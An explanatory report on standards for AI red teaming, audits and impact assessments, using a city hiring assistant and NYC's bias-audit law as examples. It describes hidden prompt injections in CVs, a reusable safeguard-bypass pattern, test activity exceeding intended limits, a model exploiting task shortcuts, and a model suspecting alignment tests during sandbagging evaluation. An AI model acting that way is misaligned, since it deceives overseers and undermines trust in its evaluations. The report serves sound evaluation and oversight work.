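# Standards for red teaming, audits and impact assessments of AI systems, and the independence and oversight of auditors

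## What are red teaming, audits and impact assessments, and why would they need common standards?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help decide who gets a job interview or a loan, but the people affected can seldom check how these systems work. Others have to check for them, and three practices have developed to do this. Red teaming is a structured attempt to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that its owner learns of weaknesses before anyone exploits them. An algorithmic audit examines a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that other people can rely on. A fundamental-rights impact assessment (FRIA) is a documented analysis, made before a system is used, of whose rights it may affect, how severely, and what the organisation will do about it. People who do this work disagree about what the three terms cover, and most of the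 case for common standards starts from that disagreement.

To see how the practices differ, suppose a city receives more job applications than its staff can read. It buys an AI assistant that reads each application and ranks the candidates. A personnel officer works down the list from the top and decides whom to interview. The supplier built the assistant on a general-purpose model, which another company trained for many uses, not specifically for hiring. The city, the supplier and the company that trained the model therefore all influence the ranking. The applicants have the most to lose from a bad ranking, but they had no say in choosing the assistant.

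### What each practice is for

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and a blue team represented the United States. Computer security specialists borrowed the idea, and AI developers borrowed it from them. A red team testing the city's assistant would behave like a dishonest applicant. Its members might hide an instruction in white text in a CV to rank the candidate first, or try to get the assistant to reveal somebody else's application. The supplier's own staff or outsiders can do this, either before the city starts using the product or long afterwards.

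Red teaming produces a list of failures, ideally with enough detail for someone else to reproduce them. A short list may mean that the assistant is robust or that the team ran out of time. Feffer and colleagues describe exercises in which testers with limited time kept probing the same area because harmful output was easy to produce there, and neglected other risks. They also cite an older security paper's view that red teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one makes people share less about the weaknesses they know of.

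Red teaming can serve different purposes. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group, distinguishes looking for unforeseen harms from testing a particular safeguard. Looking for unforeseen harms requires a broad mix of testers who are free to choose what they test. For the city, these might include former applicants and personnel staff. If the supplier has already added a filter against hidden instructions, a specialist in hidden instructions is a better tester, and may also need a fixed protocol to measure how often the filter fails.

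An auditor needs something that a red team can do without, namely a criterion: the rule, threshold or claim against which to judge the evidence. The supplier might claim that the assistant ignores age. The city might have a policy that an officer reads every application before rejecting it. A law might require figures on how often the tool selects candidates from different groups, as New York City's hiring-audit law does. The auditor takes one of these and reports whether the evidence bears it out. Audits usually come after a system is in use, according to Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of assessment methods by a British research body, which treats them as a form of external scrutiny. (Companies also audit themselves.)

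The city would carry out the FRIA itself, before the assistant ranks any applicants. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to do this for most of the systems it classes as high-risk. The assessment starts with the people affected, then turns to the software. The assistant may rank an applicant lower because illness left a gap in her work history, or may fail to recognize a foreign degree. The city has to ask which rights are at stake (at least equal treatment and privacy), how severe the harm could be, and whether a rejected candidate has anywhere to complain.

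The Ada Lovelace Institute finds five components in most methods of this family: assessors identify risks, rank them, plan mitigations, arrange to monitor what remains, and communicate the result. A mitigation is any measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe, including not using the system at all. Ranking takes judgement, so different groups may well rank the same risks differently. Canada's federal government leaves the ranking to the project team, while a process for the UK's National Health Service brings in a panel of patients, doctors and nurses.

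### Who does the assessing

Standards bodies classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing being assessed. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, defines a first-party assessment as one done by the organisation that provides the object. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a purchaser. A third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinctions.

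Writers on AI audits often distinguish first, second and third parties differently. Bogen reports a usage in which a second party is a reviewer with a contract with the auditee, the organisation under examination. If the supplier hires a firm to audit the assistant, that is second-party work in this usage. In ISO/IEC's usage, it is first-party work if the supplier controls the firm, even though the firm is a separate company, and it may be third-party work if the supplier does not. ISO/IEC's "second party" would instead describe the city trying out the assistant before buying it. Without a definition, a reader who sees "second-party audit" in a report therefore cannot tell whether it means an audit by the supplier's contractor or by the customer.

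How much control an organisation has over its assessor is a better guide to the assessor's independence than the assessor's label. Bogen asks whether the organisation decides which systems the assessor examines and what questions the assessor may ask, whether it can withhold the findings, and whether the assessor hopes for a long relationship with it or with similar clients. By these criteria, a contractor who follows the supplier's instructions on what to test and publish is closer to the supplier's own staff than to an independent assessor. Self-assessment is still useful because insiders know the system, can talk frankly to the engineers, and may be the only people who know the system exists before launch.

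The assessor's relation to the assessed also depends on what is being assessed. The city acts as a purchaser when it tests the supplier's assistant, but it assesses itself when it reviews its own hiring procedure, which includes the assistant. Its FRIA is mostly self-assessment.

### The parts of an assessment

Accountants have had longer to work out what an assessment must contain. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists five elements of an assurance engagement: a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence, and a written report. The three parties are the practitioner, the organisation responsible for the subject matter, and the intended users of the report.

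An assessment of an AI system has a claim or criterion, a scope, evidence, a conclusion, and a level of assurance, which is how much confidence the assessment justifies in its conclusion. Take the supplier's claim that the assistant ignores age. ICAEW's *The five elements* requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A criterion that only requires the assistant never to read the date-of-birth field would be incomplete, because a graduation year reveals a person's age nearly as well. The scope sets which version of the assistant the auditor examines, for which jobs, and whether the audit covers the underlying model and the officer's own choices. Evidence might include test rankings, records of past decisions, source code or interviews. The conclusion is a judgement of whether the assistant meets the criterion, and it should cover only what was in scope.

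Red teams and impact assessors work with looser versions of the same parts. For a red team, a description of the attacker and the harm to look for serves as the criterion, and transcripts of successful attacks are the evidence. For a FRIA, the criteria are the rights themselves, and much of the evidence is forecast because nobody has used the system yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines terms for the whole field. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or organisation, and assessment covers either or both.

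The level of assurance is the part that readers most easily overlook. Financial auditors distinguish reasonable assurance from a weaker grade, limited assurance, and the weaker grade is wide. AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, from Australia's auditing standards board, lets it run from just above a trivial gain in confidence to just below reasonable assurance. For that reason the practitioner's report has to summarise the procedures; the phrase "limited assurance" alone tells a reader too little. For frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

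| Level | What the conclusion rests on | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months of testing; the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value | Abilities that only sophisticated testing brings out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, mostly on direct evidence, including reruns of some of the company's own tests | Problems in systems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
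| AAL-3, high | Several years of continuous access to models, records and staff | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that no designer of the checks had thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that current practice reached AAL-1 at most, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They also concede that some other fields would not call AAL-1 work an audit. The scale suits a model developer better than a city's personnel office, but the right-hand column is useful for any assessment. Three weeks of testing from outside can support the claim "we found no evidence of this failure", but not "the system is safe".

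### Standards, laws and certificates

A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on terms, methods or thresholds. ISO and IEC publish an international standard only if at least 75% of the member bodies casting a vote approve it. Following a standard is normally voluntary, unlike following a law. ISO does not issue certificates itself, but it defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements, which may come from a standard, a regulation or a contract.

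For the city, discrimination law sets the obligation. A standard could specify how to compare the ranks of older and younger applicants. A certificate would record that an auditor applied the method to one version of the assistant and found that it passed. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, explains that a regulator can designate a standard, and a company that follows it is then presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. That presumption is only as reliable as the standard. DRCF also points out that an audit generally describes a system at one moment and for one use, and that retraining can introduce new biases. If the developer updates the general-purpose model underneath the assistant, the city's certificate may not cover the version now in use.

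### What goes wrong without common standards

Bogen observes that auditing, impact assessment, red teaming, evaluation and assurance are terms "often used interchangeably". Organisations also disagree about how the practices relate. The DRCF lists impact assessment as one method of carrying out an audit, while the Ada Lovelace Institute describes an audit as something assessors can conduct as part of an impact assessment. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for an examination of the technology alone and "assurance" when the assessor also examines the process.

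Red teaming also varies in meaning and practice. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at firms that test other companies' systems described it as simulated attack aimed at technical risks, while another interviewee compared red teams to security guards who keep harmful information from getting out. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes current practice for focusing narrowly on technical flaws in models. A team with that focus could test the city's assistant thoroughly and never notice that the officer stops reading after the first twenty names. Feffer and colleagues found that six published exercises, on systems from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and at the hacker convention DEF CON, differed in aims, teams, resources and reporting. Only three released specific examples of harmful output, and one of those released its full set of 38,961 attacks.

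Buyers can struggle to compare audits because the word covers different kinds of work. DRCF distinguishes governance audits, which check policies and paperwork, from empirical audits, which measure what a system does from its inputs and outputs, and technical audits, which examine its data and code. The city might receive two reports, both titled "Audit of the hiring assistant". One auditor read the supplier's policies, found them complete and gave a favourable opinion. The other submitted pairs of invented applications that differed only in the candidate's age, and found that the assistant regularly rated the older candidate lower. Both reports can be accurate, but neither explains the lower ratings, which would take a technical audit. If a rival supplier then presents a clean report, the city cannot tell whether the rival's product is better or its auditor checked less thoroughly.

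ICAEW allows criteria designed for the needs of particular users. An auditor who states a clear criterion and tests the system properly against it can therefore give assurance on that criterion, even if nobody else has ever used it. So DRCF goes a little too far in saying that an audit without commonly agreed standards "cannot provide assurance, only advice". But without common standards, outsiders cannot compare one auditor's result with another's, which a city choosing between two products needs to do.

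But Bogen warns that assessors who settle too early on specific metrics can hide important concerns, and an open-ended search for unforeseen harms would lose its purpose if a standard dictated every test. A standard could more safely require assessors to report which version they examined, what question they asked, what method they used, how long they spent and what access they had. ISO and IEC have started work on a technical specification of this kind for red teaming. The project, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, entered the work programme in April 2025, and its planned scope includes definitions and procedures for reporting findings. The German standards institute's entry for it, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, still listed it as a project in August 2026.

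## What would a standard for external red teaming have to specify?

Until ISO/IEC finish their specification, anyone who commissions an outside red team has to write the terms. If the city wants outsiders to attack its hiring assistant, it has to decide which harms and attackers they consider, which version they attack, who is on the team, and how much time and effort they spend. It also has to decide what counts as a successful attack and who grades it, how to rate the severity of a flaw, whether the team tests again after a repair, and who is told about the flaws.

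The six early exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared settled these matters very differently or left them open. Some organisations ran a single round of attacks, while others used the first round to decide where to look next. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two developers kept red teaming for six or seven months before release. Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers, in which "red teaming" could mean people writing attacks by hand (20 papers), people working with AI models that generated or checked attacks (42), an automated search (14), or an attack on one component (28). All six exercises found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seem to have missed, and none led the developer to withhold the model.

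That review dates from January 2024, so it is a poor guide to what companies do now. But Feffer and colleagues also turned their findings into a set of questions for future exercises, which is still a good first draft of a specification.

### The attackers and the system

The terms should begin with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they can do. The surveyed papers made very different assumptions about attackers, who in some could only type requests to the model, but in others could tamper with its training data or had enough computing power to search automatically for text that defeats its safeguards. A dishonest applicant to the city can do little more than submit a CV. A personnel officer can question the assistant directly, and an employee of the supplier might be able to alter it. If the contract names no attackers, the team may test only what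 an applicant could do, and the city may assume that a clean result also covers the officer and the supplier's employee.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that tests of safeguards match the adversary. A team with fewer resources than a real attacker will miss attacks, and one with far more can make the risk look worse than it is. The red team's report should also list the significant risks that the team knowingly did not test, as Feffer and colleagues recommend, and this list may be the most useful part of the report for a city without security specialists.

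Identifying what the team attacked takes more than the model's name, because the assistant also includes the supplier's instructions to the model, its filters, and the software that feeds it CVs. OpenAI calls the prompts, tools, memory and control software around a model its "harness", and gives examples where a different harness changed what the same model could do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's own exercises, likewise describes red teaming as attacks on whole systems that go beyond tests of the model.

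A standard should require the red team to record what it tested and how much access it had. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government institutes in nine countries and the EU. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, advises evaluators to record the model version, the settings, whether safeguards were on, and the provider, since the same model can perform differently depending on whose servers run it. Without such a record, the supplier can dismiss an unfavorable finding as a fault in an old version, or quote a favorable one for a product the team never tested.

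The contract should also state which systems the team and the model may access, and who can stop the exercise. Some cybersecurity tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which model activity went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test.

### The testers

The six early exercises used hand-picked specialists, crowds recruited online or at an event, and language models set to attack other models or themselves. The choice of attacker affected what each exercise found. Specialists had more time and sometimes received versions without safeguards. Crowds used the ordinary interface and concentrated on easy targets. The automated attackers relied on classifiers trained on existing collections of offensive text, so they could miss kinds of harm missing from those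 collections.

No single mix of people suits every system, so a standard would do better to require a description of the team than to prescribe its members. The description should cover how the organiser chose the members, what they know, which languages they speak, and who pays them. Languages matter because models can have weaknesses that appear only in some of them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how outside researchers found weaknesses in released models by prompting them in languages with little training data. If a third of the city's applicants write in Somali or Tamil and nobody on the team reads either, a report of no problems covers much less than it seems to. Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance brings in universities, independent researchers and regional experts to widen the company's own testing (Siva Kumar,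 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*).

### Why a report has to state the effort

Suppose that a hidden instruction in a CV puts the candidate at the top of the list once in every 500 attempts, so that the probability of success is *p* = 0.2%. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

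1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Ten attempts give a 2% chance of at least one success, 100 give 18%, 500 give 63%, and 1,500 give 95%. A team that stops after ten attempts will probably report no flaw, while a team that makes 1,500 will almost certainly report one in the same assistant. The city can learn very little from "we found no successful attack" unless it knows *k*. If 500 dishonest applicants try once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is also 63%.

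An attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed, here 500, so at two cents an attempt a success costs ten dollars. OpenAI recommends that reports consider the expected cost per success where evaluators can measure it, because an attack that rarely succeeds can still be a practical threat if attempts are cheap.

Real attempts are often not independent, so the number of different methods matters as much as the number of attempts. Suppose that one of 500 wordings always works and the others never do. A wording picked at random still succeeds with probability 0.2%. Repeating that wording 500 times doesn't raise the probability, because every repetition has the same outcome, but trying each of the 500 wordings once is certain to find the one that works.

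Attackers also learn from their successes. OpenAI describes a test of its GPT-5.5 model in which specialists at the UK's AI Security Institute found a reusable pattern that bypassed the safeguards across the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built a harness that carried the pattern from one request to the next. After such a discovery, each new attempt is far more likely to succeed than the early ones were, so an average success rate over the whole exercise misrepresents both periods. The success rate can also fall during an exercise. If the supplier blocks an account after a few suspicious CVs, all later attempts from that account will fail.

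A standard should therefore require reports to state the hours worked, the computing budget, the number of attempts, and how the team spread them over different methods. In another of the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should describe such a score as performance at the tested budget, not as the limit of what the model can do.

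### Success, severity and repair

The parties should define what counts as a successful attack before testing begins. This is easy for some harms, such as an assistant revealing another applicant's medical history, which hardly anyone would defend. But of the 104 papers in the 2024 survey, 69 dealt only with risks that people define or weigh differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with risks on which people agree. If the assistant favours graduates of famous universities, for example, one grader may record a failure while another considers the preference reasonable.

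Even with an agreed definition, someone has to check whether each result meets it. A model asked for another person's application may invent one, and a careless grader would count the invention as a leak. A team paid for each finding has a reason to count generously, and a supplier has a reason to count strictly, so the report should name the grader, and the transcripts should be kept. If a language model does the grading, the International Network recommends comparing its verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. Human review can change a result substantially. METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks about 13 hours long. Reviewers then found that the model had gained some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when those successes were excluded. METR was testing ability, but a red team's count of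 successful attacks depends on its graders in the same way.

A count also treats all successes alike, but one leak of the whole applicant database matters more than fifty cases where a candidate gains one place. Severity ratings are supposed to correct for this. If the standard doesn't set a scale, each supplier can invent one that rates its own flaws as minor. A rating should at least give separate reasons for how bad the harm is, how many people it could reach, and how easily an attacker could repeat it. The city can then disagree with the supplier about how bad the harm is without redoing the other two parts.

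A standard would have to require a second round of attacks after the supplier repairs a flaw. Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether developers had dealt with the risks their red teams found, because developers gave few details of the repairs and had no standard for reporting improvements. The easiest repair is to block the exact text that worked, and a retest with the same text would record that as a complete success. The retest therefore needs variants that the supplier has not seen. It also needs honest CVs, because a crude filter might reject a technical writer who lists "instructions" among her work. Both rounds need the same grading rules and comparable effort, because otherwise comparing their results means little.

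### Who hears about a flaw

In conventional security testing, the tester usually knows whom to tell about a flaw and when. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told a workshop that AI has no such routine, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). The problem is worst when the flaw is in a model that many companies build on. If the hidden instruction works because of the general-purpose model underneath the city's assistant, telling the assistant's supplier won't protect other products built on the same model.

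Longpre and colleagues report that, without clear rules, some researchers delay sharing sensitive findings or share them only with close contacts. A standard could name a recipient at each company in the chain, set a deadline for an answer and a date for publication, and state which details the tester may withhold. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian AI safety institute has argued for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method while holding back details that would help attackers. People can disagree about whether an AI system's behaviour is a flaw, so a disclosure scheme that Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented at the same 2024 workshop includes a process for settling disputes.

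### Protection for testers

Unlike a hired red team, a researcher who tests the assistant uninvited may not have permission to attack it and may breach the supplier's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues describe companies suspending researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal, and researchers choosing milder topics to avoid trouble. They propose two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would protect good-faith research from legal action as long as the researcher follows its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also agree not to suspend the researcher's account.

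A standard would have to specify who decides whether researchers are acting in good faith, because a company that decides alone can favour those it likes. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits authorise accounts, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

In the United States, the Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, CyberScoop reports. But Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointed out that AI safety research lacked the encouragement and protection that Congress gives security research. At the Stanford workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, identified the same gap for tests of bias, discrimination and harmful output. A researcher who shows that the assistant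 leaks applications may therefore be better protected than one who shows that it marks down older applicants. In January, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published safe-harbour terms for AI research that organisations can adopt.

A promise not to sue a tester binds only the organisation that makes it. HackerOne describes a safe-harbour statement as protection from legal action by the organisation that adopts it. If the supplier adopts one, the company that trained the underlying model could still sue the tester, and so could an applicant whose records the tester saw. A law could close this liability gap by barring everyone's claims, but then an applicant harmed by a careless test might have nobody to claim from. An indemnity, under which the supplier pays valid claims that others bring against the tester, would be fairer to both the tester and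 the applicant. It would also cost the supplier more, which may be why a promise not to sue is easier to offer.

### What current guidance covers

No current document settles the whole list. The International Network's guidance, completed in July 2026, covers automated tests of what models can do and expressly excludes red teaming, though its advice on records and grading still applies to a red team's work. OpenAI's playbook, from May, addresses attacks on safeguards. But OpenAI is itself a company whose models outsiders test, and the playbook lets evaluators leave out details for security or confidentiality reasons.

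ISO/IEC 42119-7, a planned specification offering guidance on red teaming for all types of AI system, would be the closest fit. Its catalogue entry lists it at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project. A companion, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, is also a draft and is to build on it for systems that generate text.

| What to specify | International Network | OpenAI | ISO/IEC 42119-7, planned scope |
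|---|---|---|---|
| Harms and attackers | Purpose of the test, but no attackers | Attacker's strategy and resources | Risks, objectives and routes of attack |
| System version | Model, provider, settings, safeguards | Model, settings, tools, harness, safeguards | Not mentioned |
| Team | No rule | No rule | Not mentioned |
| Effort | Number of trials, reasoning settings | Attempts, time, tokens, cost | Not mentioned |
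| Success and grading | Scoring rules; human checks on automated graders | Checks for false successes and faulty tasks | Not mentioned |
| Severity | No scale | No scale; cost per success as an aid | Not mentioned |
| Retest after a fix | No rule | No rule | Not mentioned |
| Disclosure of flaws | Logs, but no disclosure procedure | Contents of reports, but no disclosure procedure | Procedures for reporting findings |

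The ISO/IEC column rests on a one-paragraph scope, so its gaps say little about the eventual text. The gaps in the other two columns are more telling, because both documents are finished and neither has rules for the team, severity ratings or retests. Practitioners have other material to draw on in the meantime. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from a nonprofit software-security foundation, sets out eight phases that run from planning to remediation. A European standard, EN 304 223, already requires security testing before an AI system's release and encourages the use of independent testers, according to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*. (HackerOne sells such testing.)

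### When the model recognises the test

A red team's results apply to ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way there as it does in testing. OpenAI's playbook describes how Apollo Research, a safety lab, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers gave the model reason to think that high scores might lead the company to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. But its reasoning records showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% of samples without the incentive to do badly.

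The scores are reassuring about sandbagging in that setting, but they are weaker evidence about settings where the model doesn't suspect a test, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. If a model recognised half of a red team's attacks as staged and resisted all of those, a measured failure rate of 1% would correspond to 2% against real attackers. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.5 behaves like this.

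The International Network advises evaluators to report when a model expresses awareness that it is being tested, and warns that a model may recognise a test without expressing it. A red-teaming standard could require the same reporting, along with attacks that look like ordinary use. For the city, the attacks would be CVs in real formats, with plausible careers, sent through the normal application portal. Checking the model's reasoning requires more access than many outside testers have.

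### Would a standard teach developers to pass it?

If a standard listed 200 hidden instructions, the supplier could pass by blocking those 200, and a dishonest applicant would write a different one. OpenAI and the International Network warn of a similar problem with published test questions, which can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score.

A standard can avoid most of this by specifying what the team must report and letting it choose its attacks. The supplier gains nothing by preparing for a rule that the team must report its hours, methods and grading. But if two teams attack two assistants in different ways, the city cannot rank the products by the number of successful attacks. The International Network's guidance suggests a partial remedy, because it separates how evaluators obtain a model's outputs from how they grade them. Grading should always follow the same rules,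 though the prompts may vary with the purpose of the test.

Honest reporting does not make an exercise adequate either. A supplier could hire one tester for an afternoon, report exactly that, and still comply. A specialist would see the problem, but a personnel office might not, so the city should require a minimum amount of testing in its contract. If the city also wants a figure it can compare across suppliers, the testers could add a small set of secret attacks to their free search and replace them regularly, since each use gives a supplier another chance to learn them.

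## What would a standard for algorithmic audits have to specify?

Unlike a red team, an auditor starts from a fixed criterion. In a financial audit, managers claim that the accounts are accurate, accounting rules define accuracy, and the auditor gathers evidence and gives an opinion. Lam and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, apply the same arrangement to AI and call it a criterion audit. They have used it under New York City's Local Law 144, which has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. Researchers and officials have studied that law closely, and their mostly discouraging findings are the best guide to what an audit standard must specify.

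### The criterion audit

In a criterion audit, an independent external auditor determines whether an AI system meets the requirements of a law or another published framework. The criteria are conditions that the auditor can observe or verify, and the system complies only if it satisfies all of them. Lam and colleagues want the criteria and at least part of the result to be public, and the auditors to be trained and accredited.

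The auditor first uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the system works and who uses it. The auditee then submits documents to show that it meets each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary view. Documents can contain errors or lies, so the auditor verifies them, for instance by reading messages that staff sent at the time or by watching them repeat a calculation. The auditor then drafts a report with a result for each criterion, an overall outcome and a formal opinion. The auditee may read the draft before the auditor publishes it, but only to point out factual errors and important omissions. Finally, the system receives a certificate that records whether it passed.

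Auditors may run the tests themselves or check tests that the auditee has run. Lam and colleagues think checking is more efficient for a company with many algorithms and its own audit staff, but that direct testing is a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. If the supplier of the city's hiring assistant hands over a table of results, the auditor has to find out which applicants the supplier left out, whereas an auditor who starts from the city's own records can count everyone. Lam and colleagues all work for BABL AI, which has performed these audits since 2022, and their criteria for New York rely on checking.

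A standard for algorithmic audits would have to specify at least the criteria, the unit that the auditor examines (a model, a product or an organisation), the data, the metrics, the size of error that matters, how often to repeat the audit, and the form of the auditor's opinion. Local Law 144 specifies some of these precisely and leaves others to employers and auditors.

### What the New York law requires

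An employer covered by the law must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the bias audit on its website, and tell candidates that it uses an automated tool. The law applies to city agencies as well as private employers, so if the city with the ranking assistant were New York, its personnel office might have to comply.

Whether the law applies depends on how the officer uses the ranking. It covers machine-learning tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The assistant is therefore covered if the officer simply interviews from the top of the list, but not if the city declares that the ranking counts no more than the officer's own reading. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues,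 2024) points out that two employers with identical models can therefore have different duties. AI vendors had lobbied for a narrower definition, according to *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024).

The auditor compares how applicants fare by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't require comparisons by age or disability, so an auditor could follow it without testing the supplier's claim that the assistant ignores age. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer complies by publishing its figures, however bad they are, though other discrimination laws still apply. The law's sponsors expected publicity to discourage the use of biased tools, because applicants could avoid them and employers would want better ones.

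### The impact ratio

The central metric is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose that the city lets the assistant pass only its top-ranked applicants to the officer. Of 400 men who apply, the assistant passes on 120, and of 250 women it passes on 45:

Men: 120 / 400 = 30%

Women: 45 / 250 = 18%

Impact ratio for women: 18 / 30 = 0.60

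US federal guidelines contain a "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The assistant falls well short of 0.8, and to reach it would have to advance 24% of the women, or 60 instead of 45. But the rule is not the legal test of discrimination, and the federal agency that enforces workplace civil rights law calls it "merely a rule of thumb". An employer may be able to justify a procedure with a ratio below 0.8, and may still lose in court if the ratio is higher.

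The rule also doesn't account for sample size. In the example, the gap between men and women is 3.4 standard errors wide, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in a thousand times. If 4,000 men and 2,500 women applied and the rates were 30% and 25%, the ratio of 0.83 would pass the four-fifths rule, but the gap would be 4.4 standard errors wide, making chance an even less likely explanation. Lam and colleagues' criteria therefore call for a test of statistical significance as well as the ratio.

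For tools that score applicants, Local Law 144 replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This choice can change the result completely, and so can missing data:

| What the auditor counts | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants passed to the officer | 120 of 400 (30%) | 45 of 250 (18%) | 0.60 |
| Applicants scoring above the median | 208 of 400 (52%) | 117 of 250 (46.8%) | 0.90 |
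| Passed to the officer, if 50 more applicants of unstated sex were all women and all rejected | 120 of 400 (30%) | 45 of 300 (15%) | 0.50 |
| The same, if all 50 were women and all passed on | 120 of 400 (30%) | 95 of 300 (31.7%) | 1.06 |

The first two rows can describe the same ranking. Women do almost as well as men around the middle of the list but much worse near the top, the only part the officer sees. If the auditor treats the assistant as a scoring tool, the city publishes 0.90. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, criticise the use of the median because employers set their own cut-offs.

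The last two rows use Gerchick and colleagues' method for showing how much missing data could matter. The range from 0.50 to 1.06 is too wide to be useful, but the city can narrow it without learning anybody's sex. If its records show that the assistant selected 10 of the 50 applicants of unknown sex, the ratio cannot exceed 0.78, even if those 10 were all women and the other 40 all men. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report the selection rate for applicants of unknown sex or race, which the law doesn't require.

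Even with complete data, the ratio does not show why women do worse. The assistant may penalise career breaks, or the women who applied may have had less experience. An assistant that ranked people at random would score close to 1, so a good ratio does not prove that the tool is good either.

### What employers published

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents as a job seeker might. The students checked 391 employers, searching company websites and job platforms for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

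An employer without a posted audit may be ignoring the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. A standard could avoid this problem by requiring employers to register every hiring tool and explain any exemption they claim.

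Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues believed that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that line, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One plausible motive, suggested by Wright and colleagues, is that the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a bad ratio on a public website could help someone win much more in a discrimination case. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may simply have stopped using the tool.

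Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found worse results. By November 2024 they had collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. Part of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. Wright and colleagues' 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, about 30 in each. If the low ratios were spread randomly among the reports, about half of the reports would contain at least one.

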